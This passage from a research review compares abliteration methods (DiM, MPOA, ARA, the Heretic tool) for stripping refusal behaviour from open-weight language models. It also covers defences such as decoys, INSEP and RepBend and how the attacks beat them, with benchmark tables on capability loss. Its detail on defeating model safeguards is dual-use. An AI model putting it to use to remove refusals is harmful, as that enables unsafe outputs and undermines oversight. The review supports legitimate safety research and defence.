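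The decoy defence takes about two minutes of computation per run, against one to fifteen hours for the trained defences, and lowers the model's MMLU score by 1.3 points. In the Heretic test, which covered only one model, it cut the tool's success rate from 88.7% to 18%. RepBend, which reshapes the model's internal representations during training, cut it to 1.3%. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that training spreads refusal over many weights, which makes it harder to remove. But RepBend is not reliably strong, since simple ablation succeeded against it 81% of the time on Mistral 7B. When the attacker re-estimated the direction after each removal, the success rate was 65% against the decoys and 58% against RepBend.

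*INSEP* is a defence that also spoils the same estimate, but in a different way. It trains the model so that harmful and harmless activations overlap along the refusal direction, with further training terms that preserve refusals and ordinary answers. Its harm score under Heretic fell from 0.85 to 0.17, with no loss on MMLU. A rival defence, AMRA, scored lower still at 0.05, but only about half of that model's answers were coherent. The attacks on *INSEP* used prompts that largely overlapped with its training data, which favours the defence, and the tests did not include fine-tuning or an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model.

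Defences designed to stop people from retraining a model on harmful examples do much worse against simple edits. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested such defences on Llama-3.1-8B with 96 edits, each at a single layer. They counted a prompt as a success if any of the 96 edits produced a harmful answer. The success rate was 79% to 98% with the defences and 99% without them.

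No single edited model achieved those rates, which makes them hard to compare with Heretic's 18%. They also depend on the test. In another of Kuo and colleagues' experiments, which used a different judge model, the same kind of attack succeeded 73% of the time against a defence called SEAM and 26% against one called TAR, compared with 98% and 83% in the first experiment. When one edit was chosen in advance using separate prompts, the rates were 58% and 6%. The defences are therefore vulnerable, but to different degrees. Kuo and colleagues also devised ART, which simulates abliteration during training and reduced the 99% rate to 65%. They argue that a defence that leaves harmful knowledge in the model will stay vulnerable to attacks that only switch off refusals.

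Decoys and *INSEP* both work by corrupting the estimate of a refusal direction. ARA does not estimate one, so, as Young points out, such defences may lose some of their value. Neither Muhamed and colleagues nor *INSEP* lists ARA among the attacks tested.

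## Independent tests of refusal removal and capability loss

Lai and Weidmann mostly tested their own work. The most detailed outside tests come from Richard Young, who compared four abliteration tools in December 2025 and the methods inside Heretic in November 2026.

### Four tools on smaller models

Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tested Heretic, DECCP, ErisForge and FailSpy's abliterator at their default settings on 16 chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Heretic ran 50 trials per model, while the other three each made a single edit without a search. Heretic worked on all 16 models and FailSpy's tool on five. Young had benchmark scores for both the original and edited versions of only three models, and none of those edits came from FailSpy's tool.

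The largest differences were on GSM8K, the school maths test. The table gives each original score and the change after editing, in percentage points:

| Model | Original score | Heretic | DECCP | ErisForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 44.58 | −4.47 | −0.99 | −0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.52 | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.23 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.89 | −18.81 | +1.51 | −0.38 |

The average changes on GSM8K were −7.81 points for Heretic, −0.13 for DECCP and −0.28 for ErisForge. On MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, no tool lost as much as one point on average. Each GSM8K score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so chance could easily explain DECCP's gain on Yi but not Heretic's loss on the same model.

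Heretic appears to do poorly here, but the comparison isn't fair. Young reports refusal rates only for Heretic's edits, so the other tools may have preserved maths scores simply by barely changing the models. Heretic's average loss also depends heavily on Yi; without that model, it is 2.3 points. Each tool made only one edited version of each model.

The results have little bearing on Lai's refinements either. Young doesn't state whether projection or norm preservation was enabled. Heretic gained MPOA only in version 1.2, so these runs probably combined the plain direction with a search. According to the 2025 paper, DECCP offers both refinements, but Young's later study lists it with ErisForge as an implementation of the plain method.

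The Heretic runs gave early evidence that first-token KL divergence may not reliably predict losses in maths. Of the three models, Mistral had the highest divergence (0.317) and lost almost nothing in maths, while DeepSeek had the lowest (0.043) and lost 4.47 points.

### Plain and refined edits under the same search

The 2026 study covers ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, grouped into five pairs of an older and a newer release. Young ran each method inside Heretic 2.0 with 100 trials per model. From each search, Young took the edit with the fewest keyword refusals among those with a first-token KL divergence of at most 0.1. Young then used WildGuard to judge the edited model's answers to 972 harmful prompts kept out of the search, although 44 of these prompts matched or closely resembled prompts in the dataset the search drew on.

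The plain edit (DiM) got the same automatic tuning of direction, strength and layers as MPOA. A difference between the two therefore reflects the edit and not the care that someone took in choosing its settings, which neither Lai's leaderboard figures nor Weidmann's table could guarantee. The table gives residual refusal in per cent:

| Model | Original | DiM | MPOA | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8 | 47.4 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
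| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 | 74.3 | 14.0 | 40.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3 | 73.8 | 45.2 | 26.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3 | 90.1 | 40.4 | 0.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2 | 33.5 | 3.6 | 13.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1 | 68.3 | 65.0 | 10.8 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | 55.7 | 32.8 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6 | 28.5 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 20.6 | 13.8 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5 | 54.6 | 18.0 | 18.9 |

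MPOA removed more refusal than DiM on all ten models, by an average of 31 points. A second classifier, which detects harmful answers instead of refusals, also flagged more answers after MPOA than after DiM on every model.

Some of the gaps could be due to chance, because Heretic's search is partly random. Young repeated the searches on the two smallest models with a second random seed, and residual refusal changed by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. If the larger models vary as much, a gap would have to be about 26 points to clearly exceed this noise. Six of the ten gaps are that large, but the 3.3-point gap on Olmo-3.1-32B is far too small to distinguish from noise.

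The consistency is harder to dismiss. If the two edits were equally good, all ten gaps would point the same way only about once in 500 studies. (The true odds are somewhat less impressive, since every search started from the same seed and the runs weren't fully independent.)

The plain edit failed on Gemma-4-31B. In every trial with a first-token KL below 3 (thirty times the cap), the model still refused at least 98 of the 100 prompts used in the search. MPOA reduced the refusal rate to 40.4% without clipping extreme activations. This would be expected if outliers like those Lai found in Gemma 3 dominated the refusal direction, since projection would remove most of their influence. But Young didn't measure the activations, and extreme scaling factors, which might amplify such outliers, are even more common in Gemma-2-27B, where the plain edit did remove some refusals.

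MPOA applies projection and norm preservation together, so its lead over DiM can't be attributed to either one. SOM, another method in the study, also uses both, but it groups the harmful activations into clusters and removes several directions instead of one. It left more refusal than MPOA on seven models, including Qwen2.5-32B (42.7% against 3.9%), so the two refinements don't guarantee a good result. Testing them separately would require two more sets of runs, one for each refinement alone.

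### More removal, but not less damage

The table of refusals shows how much each method removed within one divergence budget. It doesn't show that MPOA does less harm to a model's abilities, which was the original reason for the refinements. For that, the relevant figures are the benchmark scores. Averaging Young's published changes over the ten models gives, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | DiM | MPOA | ARA |
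|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | −0.42 | −0.65 | −1.13 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | +0.06 | −0.28 | −0.74 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −0.24 | +0.04 | −0.26 |
| HumanEval (coding) | −0.12 | +0.12 | −1.23 |
| MBPP (coding) | −1.08 | −0.80 | −2.54 |
| Average of the five | −0.36 | −0.31 | −1.18 |

The 0.05-point difference between DiM and MPOA is much smaller than these benchmarks can detect, and neither edit lowered scores much on average. Across all 42 edited models in the main comparison, the average change ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points.

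MPOA therefore removed far more refusal than DiM with about the same loss in benchmark scores, which is a real improvement. Young didn't compare the two at matched refusal rates, so we don't know whether MPOA would also do less damage than DiM at the same rate. DiM might need a much stronger edit to match MPOA, and a stronger edit might well reduce ability more.

MPOA's lead over DiM also seems to shrink when the cap is raised. On the prompts used in the search, DiM left an average of 63 keyword refusals out of 100 at the cap of 0.1, and MPOA left 36. At the cap of 0.2, the averages were 45 and 31, so the gap fell by about half, and DiM had the lower count on three models. These counts are weaker evidence than WildGuard's labels on new prompts.

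Under equal caps, MPOA changed ordinary answers slightly more than DiM did, and ARA changed them most, as measured by teacher-forced divergence over whole answers. This divergence averaged 0.024 for DiM, 0.040 for MPOA and 0.099 for ARA, which means that the edited models gave the original's tokens about 98%, 96% and 91% of their former probability, on (geometric) average.

ARA also had the largest benchmark losses, mainly in coding. Its worst result was on OLMo-2-32B, where the MBPP score fell from 44.0% to 30.8%. Even without that model, its average loss over the five benchmarks would be about 0.8 points, compared with 0.2 for MPOA.

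### What the search signals miss

Heretic steers by first-token KL and keyword counts, and Young's results give reasons to distrust both.

First-token KL most clearly failed to detect capability loss in a test of a version of MPOA that Young adapted to models that rescale a matrix's output. On Gemma-4-31B, this version cut residual refusal by a further 19.9 points with a first-token KL of only 0.061, well under the cap. But the model's HumanEval score fell by 53 points, and its average over the five benchmarks fell by 21.4.

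That case is extreme, but first-token KL had almost no correlation with benchmark changes across the edited models. Teacher-forced divergence did better, but its correlation of −0.48 leaves most of the variation in benchmark losses unexplained, so it can help screen out bad edits but can't replace the benchmarks.

Over the 100 tokens that Heretic reads, keyword counts matched WildGuard on average, but the difference was statistically significant in 25 of the 42 edited models. The keyword counts were higher in some models and lower in others, so a user can't correct them by adding or subtracting a constant.

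The 2025 comparison tested keyword matching against a trained classifier on 900 answers from abliterated models. Keywords flagged 27.8% of the answers as refusals, while the classifier flagged only 4.3%. Many of the answers flagged by keywords had merely added a disclaimer. When Young dropped general words such as "illegal" and "unethical" from the list, the keyword figure fell to 3.2%, close to the classifier's. But the shorter list caught only 28% of the answers that the classifier labeled as refusals, so the similar totals hid the fact that the two methods were mostly flagging different answers.

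The lack of human labels matters less when comparing DiM and MPOA, because the gaps are mostly large and a second classifier gave results in the same direction. It matters more for small differences between methods.

### ARA and newer models

Weidmann's case for ARA was that removing a direction increasingly fails on new models. If so, residual refusal should rise from the older to the newer model of a pair after direction-based edits, and rise less after ARA. Here are the changes in percentage points, where a positive number means that the newer model refused more:

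| Pair | Unedited models | Direction-based methods, average | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, large | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen, small | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The OLMo pair fits Weidmann's account well. The unedited models refused about equally often, but residual refusal after MPOA was 3.6% in the older model and 65.0% in the newer one, while ARA worked on both. In the Mistral pair, both edits worked about as well on the newer model as on the older one. The large Qwen pair is evidence against the account, since the newer model resisted ARA more than it resisted MPOA.

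The Gemma results are harder to interpret. ARA did much better on the newer model. Refusals after direction-based edits rose slightly on that model, but the rise came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. On the public prompt sets, direction-based edits worked better on the newer Gemma than on the older one.

Each ARA result for the larger models rests on a single run, a serious weakness because the searches vary so much. In the small Qwen pair, a second seed reduced ARA's rise of 14.2 points to zero. Someone else's ARA edit of Qwen3.8-27B refused 26.4% of the same prompts, compared with 40.4% for Young's. Young allowed for variation between runs, estimating it in two ways, and only the increase for direction-based methods in the OLMo pair held up under both.

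The evidence supports a narrower claim than Weidmann's. At least one new model strongly resists direction-based edits under a tight budget, and ARA can succeed on such a model. But ARA isn't reliably stronger than MPOA, since it left less refusal than MPOA on five of the ten models and more on the other five.

A model that refuses many prompts after editing in this study may still be vulnerable to abliteration. Public edits of Qwen3.8-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B refused 1.4% and 0.7% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% and 10.8% for Young's best edits. The public edits had larger teacher-forced divergences, but their average benchmark scores were within a point of the originals. For a defender, Young's figures are an upper limit on how much refusal survives, because an attacker need not respect the study's cap.

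### Costs that benchmarks miss

An abliterated model can keep its benchmark scores and still make different judgements from the original. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this with a task unrelated to refusal. The study compared two models, one from the Gemma 4 family and one from Qwen3, with abliterated releases of each by huihui-ai. All four received the same analysts' briefs and predicted whether each of 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall over the coming week. The test covered 18 weeks with five samples per case, for 21,600 decisions in all.

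The abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. The original models never refused the task, so fewer refusals can't explain the shift. No version showed any skill at picking stocks, and the abliterated Qwen followed the required answer format as well as the original did. Abliteration apparently made the models more inclined to predict a rise without changing their competence.

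On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in Gemma. Both edited models used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions, but this result is exploratory because Fafuła finalised the list of such words only after the run.

Fafuła treats these releases as products of the standard 2024 recipe, so the result counts against the plain edit but doesn't show whether MPOA or ARA would shift decisions more or less. The study also tested only one edited release per family and had no control edit of similar size in an unrelated direction, so the added optimism could come from removing refusal in particular or from changing the weights at all.

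Downloaded models can differ from their originals in other ways. The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated template for formatting conversations, which garbled the instructions in Fafuła's first run. Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the original template, but an ordinary user might have blamed the garbling on abliteration.

Removing refusals may also bring less benefit than people expect. In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais (2026) tested ways of removing safety behaviour from models meant for security work. According to Young, one of these methods raised a model's score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50, while its rate of unsafe compliance rose from 0.10 to 0.47. Refusal was evidently not the main limit on the model's performance on those tasks.

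That method removed a single direction from the activations while the model ran. It didn't change the weights, so it isn't abliteration in the strict sense, and it is closer to the plain edit than to any refinement. Still, the same problem would apply to MPOA and ARA, because removing refusal doesn't teach a model how to do the task. Young cites a similar finding by Carleo and colleagues, whose abliterated coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into programs, but their size limited how often they succeeded.
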